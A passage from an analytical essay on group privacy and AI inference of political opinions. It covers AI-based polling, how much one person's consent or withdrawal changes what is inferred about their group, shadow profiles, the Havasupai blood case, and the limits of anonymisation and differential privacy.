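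These shares are large, but the survey is weak evidence of how many people fell silent. The unions ran it to support a lawsuit, and members who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer. The percentages also cover only respondents who had heard of the monitoring. If 40% of UAW respondents had heard of it, a 60% rate among them would be 24% of all respondents. The higher rates among noncitizens are more informative, because a real chilling effect should be strongest among those with the most to lose. A better test would compare activity on the accounts of citizens and noncitizens in the same union before and after the first arrests, which would not rely on people remembering or explaining their own behaviour.

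Testimony from the Massachusetts trial supports the same conclusion. Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers* describes students and faculty censoring themselves, and reports that the government revoked more than 300 student visas in the first half of 2025. Judge Young found that officials had meant to discourage speech, but that doesn't show how much they discouraged. Most of the fear probably came from the arrests, and it is hard to say how much AI added, beyond making it more plausible that somebody would notice any given post.

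Other researchers have studied which inferences people fear. Gajavalli and colleagues asked 400 college and university students to imagine that AI had inferred personal data about them, such as their demographics, personality or emotional state. Some students considered software that predicts who will drop out of a course, and the rest considered software that picks the best job candidate. The researchers then asked each student whether they expected any of 14 harms, including manipulation and discrimination.

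Students expected inferences about demographics or personality to lead to stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but were much less likely to consider the information itself private. Their answers also depended on the purpose. They thought inferring someone's creativity or motivation was likely to lead to biased decisions in education, but not in hiring. Women, older students and non-white students worried more than men, younger students and white students. The study was about courses and jobs, so it can't show how people feel about having their politics inferred, but it supports the view that much of the harm comes from how inferences are used.

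Inference can also harm the public by misinforming its leaders. Harvard's Ash Center describes an experiment with an early AI model whose training data ended in September 2021. The researchers asked the model to answer as liberals and as conservatives about US intervention in the war in Ukraine. Simulated liberals mostly opposed it and compared it to the Iraq war, while simulated conservatives supported it. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 had already reversed this partisan divide.

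A Democratic senator who relied on those answers would have misjudged their voters. Current systems can read the news, which helps with this failure, but Cerina's 2024 polls used recent posts and still missed the movement of Hispanic voters towards Trump. Such mistakes first harm the people whose views have changed, because parties keep addressing those people's old opinions.

People who stop posting can make an estimate wrong. In the driving-charge district, 35% of older non-graduates support the charge. If fear stops half of these supporters from posting, support among the older non-graduates who still post falls to 21%, and the estimate for the district falls from 49% to about 43%. The firm would report that the charge had become less popular, when some of its supporters had only stopped posting.

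### The case for making the inferences

Not knowing what a group thinks also does harm. Councils decide on driving charges even when they don't know what shift workers or recent immigrants want, and they tend to hear from people who have time to attend meetings. Reaching people who rarely answer surveys is expensive, and few places can afford their own poll. Cerina and Duch found that a language model could estimate a state's vote reasonably well from ordinary posts. If the method works for smaller places and other questions, a council could learn something about people who would never answer its survey.

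The method is least reliable in the cases that matter most to this argument. Small samples and simulated respondents tend to represent minorities poorly, and the method misses people who don't post unless it uses outside data. A poor estimate can be worse than none if it leads a council to think it no longer needs to ask people. But a council can check the estimate against a small, careful survey, and the two together may cost less than a large survey.

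In *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling*, Cerina and Rouméas (2025) defend AI election polls because their detailed predictions could be good for electoral democracy. Cerina also develops such polls. Cerina and Rouméas discuss four objections, concerning privacy, autonomy, tactical voting and manipulation, which differ a good deal in strength.

The privacy objection is that collecting, storing and publishing detailed data on voting preferences can harm people. A pollster can reduce the risk by deleting the labels on individual accounts after adding them up, and by publishing figures only for large groups. Mobilewalla instead kept its records for years. AI polls are attractive for their fine detail, but a figure for a street with ten voters is close to a label on each of them. A pollster who publishes figures only for large groups loses some of the method's value.

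According to the autonomy objection, polls interfere with voters forming their own judgement, for example by tempting them to side with the majority. The objection applies to any published poll. Voters also hear from canvassers, newspapers and relatives, and few people think this stops them from judging for themselves.

One objection to estimating a district's political opinions is that people shouldn't use forecasts to vote tactically. Suppose a district has three candidates and a voter's favourite is far behind in third place. A reliable local estimate lets the voter choose between the two who can win. Voters already do this using guesses and party leaflets, so a good estimate would improve a decision they make anyway, but a bad one could lead them to abandon a candidate who had a chance.

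Manipulation is the most serious of the four because estimates based on public posts are vulnerable to it. In the driving-charge example, the firm found 50 accounts belonging to older non-graduates, each standing for 80 residents. Ten fake accounts of this type, all in favour of the charge, would raise the type's apparent support from 35% to 46%. The estimate for the district would rise from 49% to 53%, so a minority would look like a majority. Cerina's 2024 polls used a language model to remove accounts that did not belong to real people, but the same kind of model can write convincing posts for fake accounts. Traditional pollsters are less exposed to manipulation because they choose whom to contact.

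Even a sound estimate can do harm if officials give it too much authority. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, see AI as a tool for discovering what a public might agree on, but warn against using it to make binding decisions or to justify decisions politicians have already taken. The Knight Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the broader criticism that proposals to improve democracy with AI often rest on unstated assumptions about how democracy works. A council that treats the 49% as a vote assumes that democracy consists of counting opinions. It also leaves out the campaign before a vote, when supporters of the charge could have tried to persuade some of the other 51%.

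## Who can consent to inferences about a group?

Individual consent gives people little protection against inferences about a group, because data from members who consent reveals much the same things about members who refuse. A few communities, such as Native American tribes, have governments that can refuse research on everyone's behalf before it starts. When firms estimate a group's politics, the group usually has no comparable government, and leaders with the power to refuse might use it to hide what their members think.

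### What volunteers reveal about everyone else

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, use the phrase "tyranny of the minority" for the problem that information disclosed by a few people can be used to infer the same information about many others. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A small number had joined the company's baby shower registry. Analysts looked for shopping habits that set these women apart, then searched for the same habits in other customers' records. Those customers had told Target nothing about a pregnancy, and they could not have prevented the inference by staying off the registry.

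The same thing can happen in the driving-charge district. Suppose 300 of its 10,000 adults tell the firm their views and let it see their card purchases, and that these volunteers match the district exactly. The firm estimates support for the charge at 49%. The volunteers include 120 older non-graduates, of whom 42 support the charge. One of the 42 withdraws, and the firm deletes her data. Support among the remaining older non-graduates is now 41 out of 119, or 34.5% instead of 35%, and the estimate for the district drops from 49.0% to 48.8%. With 300 volunteers the margin of sampling error is nearly six points, so nobody would notice the change. The firm can also still label her, now giving her a 34.5% chance of supporting the charge based entirely on other people's answers.

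Larger withdrawals would affect the estimate, but not in the way those leaving would want. If half the volunteers left at random, the firm would still expect an estimate of around 49%, with a margin of error of about eight points. If all 120 older non-graduates left together, the multilevel model would estimate their support from the views of similar people. It might put that support at 55%, halfway between the figures for young non-graduates and older graduates. The district estimate would then rise to 57%, and the group that had refused to take part would appear to support a charge that most of its members oppose.

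The 9,700 residents who never volunteered have slightly more control over whether the firm labels them than over its estimate of the district's support. The firm can't label people from their purchases if it has no record of those purchases, but it can estimate the district's support from the volunteers' data and the census alone.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that the closer the people who consent come to being a representative sample, the less difference any one person's refusal makes. Volunteers are often unrepresentative, which makes inferences about the group less accurate, but people who didn't volunteer still have no choice about whether those inferences are made.

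Clearer privacy notices would not solve this either. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that a notice simple enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and that companies can't describe uses nobody has thought of yet.

### The price of a neighbour's data

Economists use the word "externality" for a cost that a transaction imposes on someone outside it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, built a mathematical model in which selling personal data imposes such a cost.

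In the model's simplest version, a platform wants to know a trait of two people, such as how strongly each favours the driving charge. The trait has a variance of 1 across people, and the correlation between the two people's traits is ρ (rho). Each person's data show their trait plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1. The model measures lost privacy as "leaked information", the amount by which data reduce the average squared error of the platform's guess. A unit of leaked information is worth 1 to the platform, and keeping it private is worth v to the person. The platform makes each person a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

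Suppose v is 2, so both people value their privacy at twice what the information is worth to the platform. If their traits are unrelated, selling leaks 0.5 units. A seller would want at least 1.00 for data worth 0.50 to the platform, so no sale happens, which is the best outcome for everyone taken together.

Now suppose ρ is 0.9. If one neighbour sells, that alone leaks ρ²/2, or about 0.41 units, about the other. If both sell, about 0.63 units leak about each of them. So once your neighbour has sold, selling your own data leaks only another 0.22 units, which costs you 0.44. The general formula for the lowest price a person will accept when the other has sold is

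price = v(2 − ρ²)² / 2(4 − ρ²)

and an offer of 0.45 is therefore just enough. The table shows how much better or worse off a person is, compared with a world in which nobody sells.

| | Neighbour refuses | Neighbour sells |
|---|---|---|
| Person refuses | 0 | −0.81 |
| Person sells for 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.80 |

If each neighbour expects the other to sell their data, both sell, and each ends up 0.80 worse off. The platform gains about 0.18 on each. The low price is a poor measure of how much they value privacy, because each is paid only for information that the other's data doesn't already reveal.

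In the table, it is also a stable outcome for both people to refuse. If each expects the other to refuse, refusing is better, because selling alone loses 0.55. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when there are several stable outcomes, the platform can bring about the one that suits it. That seems reasonable for millions of strangers, who can't make agreements with one another. But two neighbours who trusted each other could agree to refuse, and that possibility is the best economic argument for letting groups decide together.

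In the model with many people, everyone who values their privacy less than the platform values their data will sell. The market works well if the data of people who don't sell is uncorrelated with anybody else's. If a non-seller's data is correlated with a seller's, the market becomes inefficient once the non-seller values privacy highly enough. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with two communities of ten people, where one community values privacy at 0.9 and the other above 1. Fairly small correlations between the communities can make the market worse than no market. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem.

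The model shows how a data market can fail, but not how much people lose in practice, because it doesn't measure how much anyone values their privacy. It also supports some sharing, since selling data is efficient where v is 1 or less for everybody, and a ban would then waste useful information. Whether this applies to political opinions depends on whose they are. Acemoglu and colleagues list concealing dissident activities among the reasons for wanting privacy, and a dissident's v could be very high, while a resident with mild views on parking may not care who knows about those views.

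### Profiling through contacts

Friends tend to be alike, so one person's data can reveal something about the people they know. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) explains how a social network could build a profile of someone who never joined. When members upload their contact lists, the company can see which email addresses have no account and which members know the owner of each address. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested the idea on the past growth of a social network by predicting the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. The predictions improved as the network grew and as members disclosed more of their contacts, and each effect strengthened the other. Garcia cautioned that this does not mean platforms are building such profiles, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy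 is no longer a personal choice*.

Cambridge Analytica's quiz also reached up to 87 million people, mainly through friends who took it, but the app copied those people's own data, whereas the non-members Garcia studied had given the network none.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, measured how much of a person's writing is predictable from other people's. They took about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each mentioned most often, and calculated the largest share of a user's words that any method could predict. The user's own earlier posts gave about 53%, and the posts of eight or nine contacts gave about the same. Extrapolating to many more contacts gave 61%, or 64% with the user's own posts included. On that basis, they claim that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy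 after someone deletes an account.

Posts by randomly chosen strangers reached 51%, because people use the same common English phrases and comment on the same news. A person's real contacts added only about 10 percentage points, which is meaningful but much less than 95%. The calculation also sets an upper limit on how well a person's words can be predicted, and it makes no predictions about their views.

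A person's contacts can also expose that person's communications directly. Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age*, studied a month of mobile phone records. An observer who watches 1% of users sees about 2% of the communications, since each call or message has two ends. An observer who can also see the communications of everyone those users contact, as US surveillance rules then allowed, sees up to 46%.

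None of these studies tested whether contacts reveal a non-member's politics. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) summarises the closest evidence, which is that estimates of American Twitter users' politics based on the politicians they followed agreed closely with their voter registration. Political ties are clearly informative, but these users chose whom to follow. A non-member doesn't choose which politicians a sister follows, and her follows are probably weaker evidence of the non-member's politics.

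The problem may grow as people give AI assistants access to their email and calendars, which are full of other people's information. *IDP-Bench* (2026) is the first benchmark designed to test whether language models understand that personal data can concern several people. Earlier tests generally used scenarios involving only one person.

### Can people foresee the inferences?

Consent means little if people can't tell what they are revealing. In *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information, such as a name or phone number), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 American adults could judge what a text reveals. Each participant read four short texts and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes from them, including age, location, income and occupation. Each text revealed exactly one of the eight.

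Participants spotted the revealing attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%, which is well below chance. 8% got all four right, and 14% missed all four. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots, and education made no detectable difference.

The researchers then told participants which attribute the text revealed, asked them to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer that attribute, and ran the rewrites through the same inference procedure.

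| Who rewrote the text | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT, with a simple prompt | 50% |
| Rescriber, replacing details with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using vaguer wording | 12% |

Rescriber is a tool for removing personal information from prompts. Its figures cover only the 78% of texts in which it found personal information, and it was not designed to stop inferences of this kind.

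One text mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but few palaces have such a story and the model still identified Munich. One participant hid the city by writing about a "local ghost story spot", replacing the monarch with a man and dropping the word "ornate". In many other rewrites, participants changed the wording but left the clue in place.

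Wang and colleagues examined 124 of the participants' rewrites to see which strategies worked. Paraphrasing, the most common strategy, succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 71% for making the text more ambiguous, 67% for replacing details with general terms, and 63% for deleting them. The order is more informative than the percentages, because the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, and only about 14 of the 124 used ambiguity.

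The texts were synthetic, and none of the eight attributes was a political opinion, so the study doesn't show how well people hide their politics. The task was too easy in one respect, because participants knew which attribute to hide, while someone posting online has to guess. Some signals are also harder to notice than words, such as the adverts people are shown, which few would think of as something they disclose. Help Net Security's *Privacy risks sit inside the ads that fill your social media feed* describes research in which a Google model guessed party preference from the adverts Facebook had shown to 891 users. It was right only about 35% of the time, but that was better than random guessing or guessing from demographics.

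Even if someone could rewrite their posts so that AI could not label their political opinions, this would not change what AI could infer about their group from other people's posts.

### What the Havasupai case shows about community consent

Research ethics has a partial answer. In research with Indigenous peoples, a community's own authorities may have to approve a study before researchers ask individuals to take part. Individuals can still refuse, so the community's consent is a safeguard in addition to their own.

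The best-known dispute concerns the Havasupai Tribe, whose members live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), the Arizona Court of Appeals described how it began. In 1989 a tribal member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into what seemed an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her that the Havasupai probably would not be interested in that, but she applied for a grant to study schizophrenia anyway. Researchers took blood from more than 200 members between 1990 and 1992.

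Kabata (2024), in *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, reports that the Havasupai tribal council had authorised a study of diabetes, while the consent forms referred to studying "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The researchers found no genetic explanation for the diabetes, but they and others went on using the samples. An investigation later counted 23 publications, 8 of them on diabetes. The other 15 concerned schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of ancient peoples from Asia. The migration work contradicted the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon.

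The Tribe learned of this in 2003 and banished the university's staff from its reservation. Its legal claim distinguished two injuries, one to the personal privacy of members and one to "the cultural and religious privacy of the Havasupai Tribe". The second resembles an objection to a group estimate, because a finding about where the Havasupai came from describes every member, including those who gave no blood. Jeremy Laurance of The Independent wrote in *Havasupai blood case marks a loss for science* that the Tribe feared such findings could weaken its claim to its land, which would also affect every member.

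No court decided whether the Tribe was right. A federal judge dismissed the claim the Tribe had brought on its members' behalf. *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Chicago-Kent College of Law, 2009) reports that the judge also dismissed the individual members' claim that they had not given informed consent. In 2008 an appeals court revived the remaining claims on a procedural point about how the plaintiffs had notified the state. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that the university settled in April 2010 and paid 41 members a total of $700,000. The university also returned the blood samples.

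According to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, Markow told *Nature* that the claims had no basis and would have failed at trial. The consent form partly supports this, since its wording covers schizophrenia, but the wording is much harder to read as covering ancient migration. Drabiak-Syed (2016), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argues that researchers should count harm to a group, its culture and its dignity among the risks of a study.

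Putting this into practice has been slower. The systematic review *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* assessed 38 sets of guidelines. Many included promises to protect a community from harm without specifying how researchers should do it.

### Who speaks for the group?

Community consent worked as well as it did for the Havasupai because they had a council with recognised authority over a defined people. Kabata contrasts them with the San of southern Africa, who are scattered across several countries. In 2009 researchers sequenced DNA from four San elders in Namibia, who had consented in video recordings. Three organisations representing the San objected that the researchers should have asked for the organisations' permission too. But one of the three covers only South Africa, and a researcher who interviewed San people there found that they made their own decisions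 without consulting it. The organisations also objected to the word "bushmen" as demeaning, and the research team replied that the participants had chosen it.

Disagreement within a group is harder to deal with when the inference is about politics, because the people best placed to give or refuse consent for the group are often those whom an honest estimate could embarrass. A council that turns down a diabetes study deprives willing members of a possible benefit, but union leaders who could turn down an estimate of their members' opinions would also gain something from refusing. If the leaders have endorsed a candidate and the estimate would show that 45% of members prefer the opponent, the dissenters have an interest in the figure coming out, while the leaders have an interest in suppressing it. A government could use the same power to stop outsiders from learning how unpopular it is.

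Demographic categories have no one to ask, since no association has a mandate from everyone in them.

Members of algorithmic groups also don't know they belong to them. The people advertisers label "rollercoaster romantics" have never met, and the group may change whenever someone retrains the model. A firm could write to everyone in the group to ask for consent, but it would first have to decide who is in it. If the group consists of people the model classifies as holding an unpopular opinion, the firm has to infer their opinions before it can ask permission to do so. The letter could also reveal the label to anyone else who opened it.

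### Does anyone need permission to draw a conclusion?

Defenders of inference can argue that it needs no consent, because people draw conclusions about others all the time. Doctors treat patients based on trials those patients took no part in, and economists estimate what households will do from the behaviour of other households. On this view, if the evidence is lawful, drawing conclusions from it should be lawful too.

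For group estimates this is a strong argument. A right to refuse would belong to powerful groups as well as weak ones. If a researcher wanted to use public records and posts to estimate how many landlords favour turning away tenants on benefits, few people would think the researcher needed the landlords' permission. The Havasupai case is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the researchers had obtained the blood from people who believed they were helping to study diabetes. If an archaeologist had reached the same conclusion about migration from stone tools, members of the tribe might have been just as offended, but it would be hard to argue that the archaeologist needed their consent. The donors' fair objection was to the use of their blood beyond what they thought they had agreed to.

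The word "lawful" is important to this defence. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla kept location data from advertising auctions even though the auctions' rules forbade this, so the defence would not have covered its report on protesters. The defence is also weaker for very small groups, because figures for them come close to labels on individuals.

Labels attributed to individuals are a harder case. A neighbour does nothing wrong by seeing a campaign poster in a window and concluding that the resident supports the candidate. But the resident chose to display the poster, and the neighbour probably won't keep a record of it. A firm's label may be based on other people's answers and concern something the resident has kept private. It can also last for years, and someone else can buy, steal or demand it. Canvassers have long written down similar guesses, which suggests that a label isn't wrong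 in itself. The comparison with the neighbour justifies forming a belief about a person better than it justifies storing one.

Obtaining evidence of someone's politics lawfully does not justify what people do with it. An employer who hears a job applicant speak at a public meeting has excellent evidence of the applicant's politics, but may still be wrong to reject the applicant because of them. The applicant's consent would not settle the matter, because someone who needs a job may agree to almost anything.

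Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that consent has too often been the only check in data protection, and that once people have given it, almost any practice becomes acceptable. They compare this with medicine, where patients who sign a consent form have other protections as well, because experts and review boards have already asked whether the likely benefit justifies the risk. Reviewers of the driving-charge project would likewise ask what the firm's client planned to do with the 49%, and with any labels behind it, before the firm recruited any volunteers.

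## Does anonymising the data protect the group?

Anonymising data can protect the people who supplied it, but it barely affects what the data reveals about their group. An organisation can remove names, publish only totals, or add random noise to the totals, and each step makes it harder to connect a record with a person. None of these steps removes a finding that most members of a minority hold a certain opinion, and anyone can apply that finding to members who never supplied data. EU data protection law mostly stops applying once data is anonymous, even though the data can still reveal the group's opinions.

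### Removing names and publishing totals

Deleting the names of the driving-charge volunteers would not change the firm's estimates, because the model never used the names. The volunteers might also still be identifiable. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) cites a finding that zip code, birth date and gender are enough to identify people with 87% accuracy.

Totals hide individuals better, but not completely. Suppose the firm reports that 42 of its 120 older non-graduates support the charge and then, after one woman withdraws, that 41 of 119 do. Anyone who knows that she left can work out that she supported the charge. Large sets of tables are riskier, because software can search for the individual records that would produce all the totals. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) describes how the US Census Bureau tried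 this on its 2010 figures. The Bureau reconstructed records from the published tables and matched them to people whose address, age and sex it already knew. It matched 85% of people and inferred their race and ethnicity correctly 75% of the time. In response, it added noise to the 2020 census figures.

Aggregate data can also do harm without exposing anybody's record. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of where its users ran and cycled, based on about a billion activities. The map showed no names and left out activities marked as private. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map revealed military bases. In countries such as Syria and Afghanistan, where few local people used the app, soldiers' jogging routes stood out as bright lines on a dark background.

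The map could have helped an attacker find a base and learn its layout, which endangered everyone there, including people who had never used Strava. A soldier who deleted the app would have changed little as long as others kept recording their runs on the same paths. In August 2018 the US Department of Defense barred personnel in operational areas from using the location features of their devices. The ban protected the group because it did not depend on each soldier's choice.

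### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were left out. A method M has this property if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

M is the procedure that turns the data into a published result, including any random noise it adds. Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the result from D falls in S, which might be "any count above 630". The number e is about 2.718. The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how far the two probabilities can differ. If ε is 0, they must be equal, so the result can't depend on the data. A larger ε allows a larger difference.

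Suppose researchers survey 1,000 members of a minority and 620 of them hold a particular view. One person can change this count by at most 1, so the researchers can achieve ε = 0.1 by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which makes small amounts more likely than large ones. The chance that the published count exceeds 630 is then 18.4%. If one of the 620 had stayed out of the survey, the chance would have been 16.6%. The first figure is e^0.1, or about 1.1, times the second, which is the largest ratio allowed when ε = 0.1.

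The noise shifts the published share by one percentage point on average, so it might come out as 61% or 63%. The survey's margin of sampling error is already three points.

The noise does protect each respondent. Suppose somebody knows 999 of the 1,000 answers and initially assumes that the remaining respondent has a 62% chance of holding the view. An exact count would reveal that respondent's answer. The table shows how much a noisy count could reveal.

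| ε | Average shift in the count | Typical published share | Highest possible estimate for the last respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 52% to 72% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 61% to 63% | 64.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 61.9% to 62.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 62.0% | Over 99.9% |

Only the smallest ε blurs the finding about the minority, and it does so by making the survey nearly useless. Even that ε would not blur the finding in a large survey, because with 100,000 respondents, a shift of 100 in the count changes the share by only 0.1 points.

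If the minority has 200,000 members, the researchers never surveyed 199,000 of them, so the data contains no records of those people that adding noise could protect. An employer who had guessed that 30% of the minority held the view might now assume a 62% chance that any member who applies for a job holds it.

Differential privacy gives some protection to small sets of people. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that if one person has a guarantee of ε, any k people together have a guarantee of kε. Specialists call this "group privacy", although it covers only hiding several people's records at once. If Strava had given each user a guarantee of 0.1, three runners at a remote base would together have had 0.3. Any given map would then have been at most 1.35 times as likely with their runs as without them, so the map could not have reliably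 revealed the base. For 300 runners, the guarantee would be 30 and the map could be about 10 trillion times as likely, which is no protection. According to the guidelines, differential privacy does not protect secrets "embedded in the data of many people", and the opinion of a minority is usually such a secret.

### Is it a breach of privacy to learn about a group?

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not learn without it. By that standard, the 62% figure breaches the privacy of every member of the minority, because it changes what the employer believes about each of them. But Dalenius also wrote that eliminating all such disclosures was "not operationally feasible", according to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017).

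Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet the standard. In her example, somebody knows only that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that supplies the average then reveals Gross's height, whether or not she is in it. Dwork therefore proposed a weaker promise, that taking part will make almost no difference to what happens to a person. She acknowledged that "a bad disclosure can still occur", but the person's own data will not be the cause.

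Supporters of this approach argue that an unwanted inference breaches a person's privacy only if including that person's own information caused it. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), several of them from the Census Bureau, use the example of a large American study that followed volunteers until 1972 and established that smoking causes cancer. An insurer can infer from the study that a smoker born in 1985 has a higher risk of lung cancer, and charge more. The smoker may not want this inference, but they argue that the study can't have breached the privacy of someone who was not yet born.

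Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues applied the same argument to ethnicity in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). They were replying to a team that had used names and addresses to predict the race of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were as accurate with the new, noisier census data as with the old data, and the team concluded that the new method might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues replied that census data are supposed to show how names, places and ethnicity are related, and that counting this as a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack". They also pointed out that the prediction for a voter could change if she moved house, so it was not really about her.

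This is a good reason not to blame the census, but it does little for the voter, because anyone who uses the prediction will use her current address. Francis tested a very simple way of making such predictions on a version of the 2010 census figures with the new noise. The method was to guess that every adult belonged to the largest racial and ethnic group in their census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures. The guesses covered 98% of people and were right 75% of the time on average. For 11% of people they were almost always right, because everybody in the block belonged to the same group. The Bureau's own attack had needed each person's age and sex as well as their address to reach 75%.

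Francis did not conclude that the new protection had failed, because the Bureau says the protection allows accurate inferences from group data. But for the 11%, the block's figure acts as a label assigned to them.

The comparison with smoking also has a limit. A smoker who learns about the risk can quit, so the finding that raises their insurance premium may also save their life. Members of a minority gain less from learning that 62% of them hold an unpopular view, and the figure gives a hostile employer a reason to avoid them. They may still benefit if, for example, it leads a legislator to take their views seriously. The comparison shows that a general finding takes nothing from the people it describes, but not that publishing it is harmless.

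Critics of the narrow definition start from what other people can learn about someone. They began making this argument in 2011, and many were concerned with people whose data are related. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) uses the term "inferential privacy" for limits on what other people's records reveal about someone. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a mother and son, Ada and Byron, who consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer is also evidence about Ada. The guarantee limits the effect of each answer on the published result, but if both take part, Ada's health affects both answers, so its effect on the result can be twice as large.

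Two of the critics in 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, later co-wrote the census paper. They had argued that hiding the evidence of a person's participation requires assumptions about how people's records are related. This objection was narrower than a claim that all inference breaches privacy.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes "your secrets" from "secrets about you". As Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025) explain in *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, differential privacy protects your secrets, which others can learn only if you share information about them. Secrets about you include anything sensitive that concerns you, even if people can work it out from other sources. For example, a resident's exact answer to a survey about the driving charge is her secret, but the firm's estimate, based on her neighbours' answers, that there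 is a 35% chance she supports the charge is a secret about her.

McSherry doubts that people can expect privacy for every secret about them, since preventing others from inferring those secrets would also prevent much of science. He challenged critics to explain why protection from such inferences should count as privacy, and Tschantz and colleagues knew of no work that had explicitly replied. One possible reply is predictive privacy, the idea that predicting sensitive information about people from other people's data can itself wrong them.

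Both sides accept that the inference happens and can hurt people, and much of the dispute is about whether to call the harm a loss of privacy. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) treats the harms that follow from a statistical finding as an ethical matter, separate from the privacy harms of collecting and using a person's data. This distinction is useful as long as somebody takes responsibility for the ethical matter. A company can truthfully tell members of a minority that it protected their survey answers with differential privacy, and they may wrongly take this to mean that nobody can use the survey to draw conclusions about them.

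### Where experts draw the line now

Recent proposals define more precisely what counts as a breach. Bun, Carmosino and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Demographic Coherence*, start from the principle that taking part in a study should not by itself change how others treat a person. They test a data release in four steps:

1. Split the people in the dataset at random into two equal halves.
2. Produce the release from one half only.
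3. Build a model from the release that gives each person a score between −1 and 1, for example for how likely they are to have a disability.
4. Compare the scores in the two halves.

A release passes if no model that anyone could build from it is likely to score the two halves very differently. The organisation sets α, the size of difference it will tolerate, and β, the highest probability it will accept of a difference that large. The full test also compares the halves within subgroups, because harm to a small minority could be missed in an average over the whole population.

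The researchers use real data on disability to show how anonymisation can fail. They imagine a government that removes names and locations from the records it releases but keeps whether each person has a cognitive disability. A model built from the release was substantially more likely to identify people with a cognitive disability if the release included their records. An employer using the model could therefore disadvantage people because they had taken part.

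Every differentially private release passes the test if ε is small enough, although the general proof may require an ε too small for many practical uses. The researchers also prove that, with enough people, publishing the exact result of a yes-or-no vote passes without added noise, because it reveals how many people voted yes but not which ones.

The minority survey would therefore pass the test too. If the researchers published the share from 500 of the 1,000 respondents, an employer could give every member of the minority the same score, including the other 500 respondents and the 199,000 people outside the survey. The test checks whether members who took part fare worse than members who did not, so it can't detect that employers treat the whole minority badly.

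An expert panel drew a similar boundary for synthetic data, which are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), 13 privacy specialists scored a set of statements anonymously over three rounds. They agreed that synthetic data can disclose a person's attributes in a meaningful sense only if that person was in the original dataset, and that treating accurate predictions about anyone else as a fault "requires a broader ethical framework".

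The panel also endorsed comparing predictions for people in the dataset with predictions for people outside it. Suppose synthetic records based on the minority survey let someone guess respondents' views correctly 64% of the time and other members' views 62% of the time. The two extra percentage points would count as possible disclosure and the 62% as general knowledge.

The specialists were also wary of relying on differential privacy alone. They agreed that ε is an adequate measure of disclosure risk only when it is close to 0. According to the study, companies and governments have used values from 0.1 to more than 18. At ε = 18, the formula allows a result to be about 66 million times as likely with a person's record as without it. The actual risk may be much lower, but the organisation would have to run tests to find out.

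The study states that releasing and analysing data can harm people outside the dataset, and that measures of disclosure cannot capture this harm. The organisers chose the panel for its technical knowledge and did not include patients' representatives or members of ethics committees. The panel was therefore well placed to judge what the measures can detect, but not to decide what the broader framework should contain.

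## Can a group have a right to privacy?

An organised group, such as a union or a church, can plausibly have a right to keep its deliberations from outsiders. It is much harder to show that an algorithmic group has a right not to be profiled, because such a group can't know about the right, use it or give it up. Defenders of group privacy still make a good case that inferences about groups can wrong people whom rules about individual data don't protect. They disagree about whether the claim belongs to each member, to the group itself or to society.

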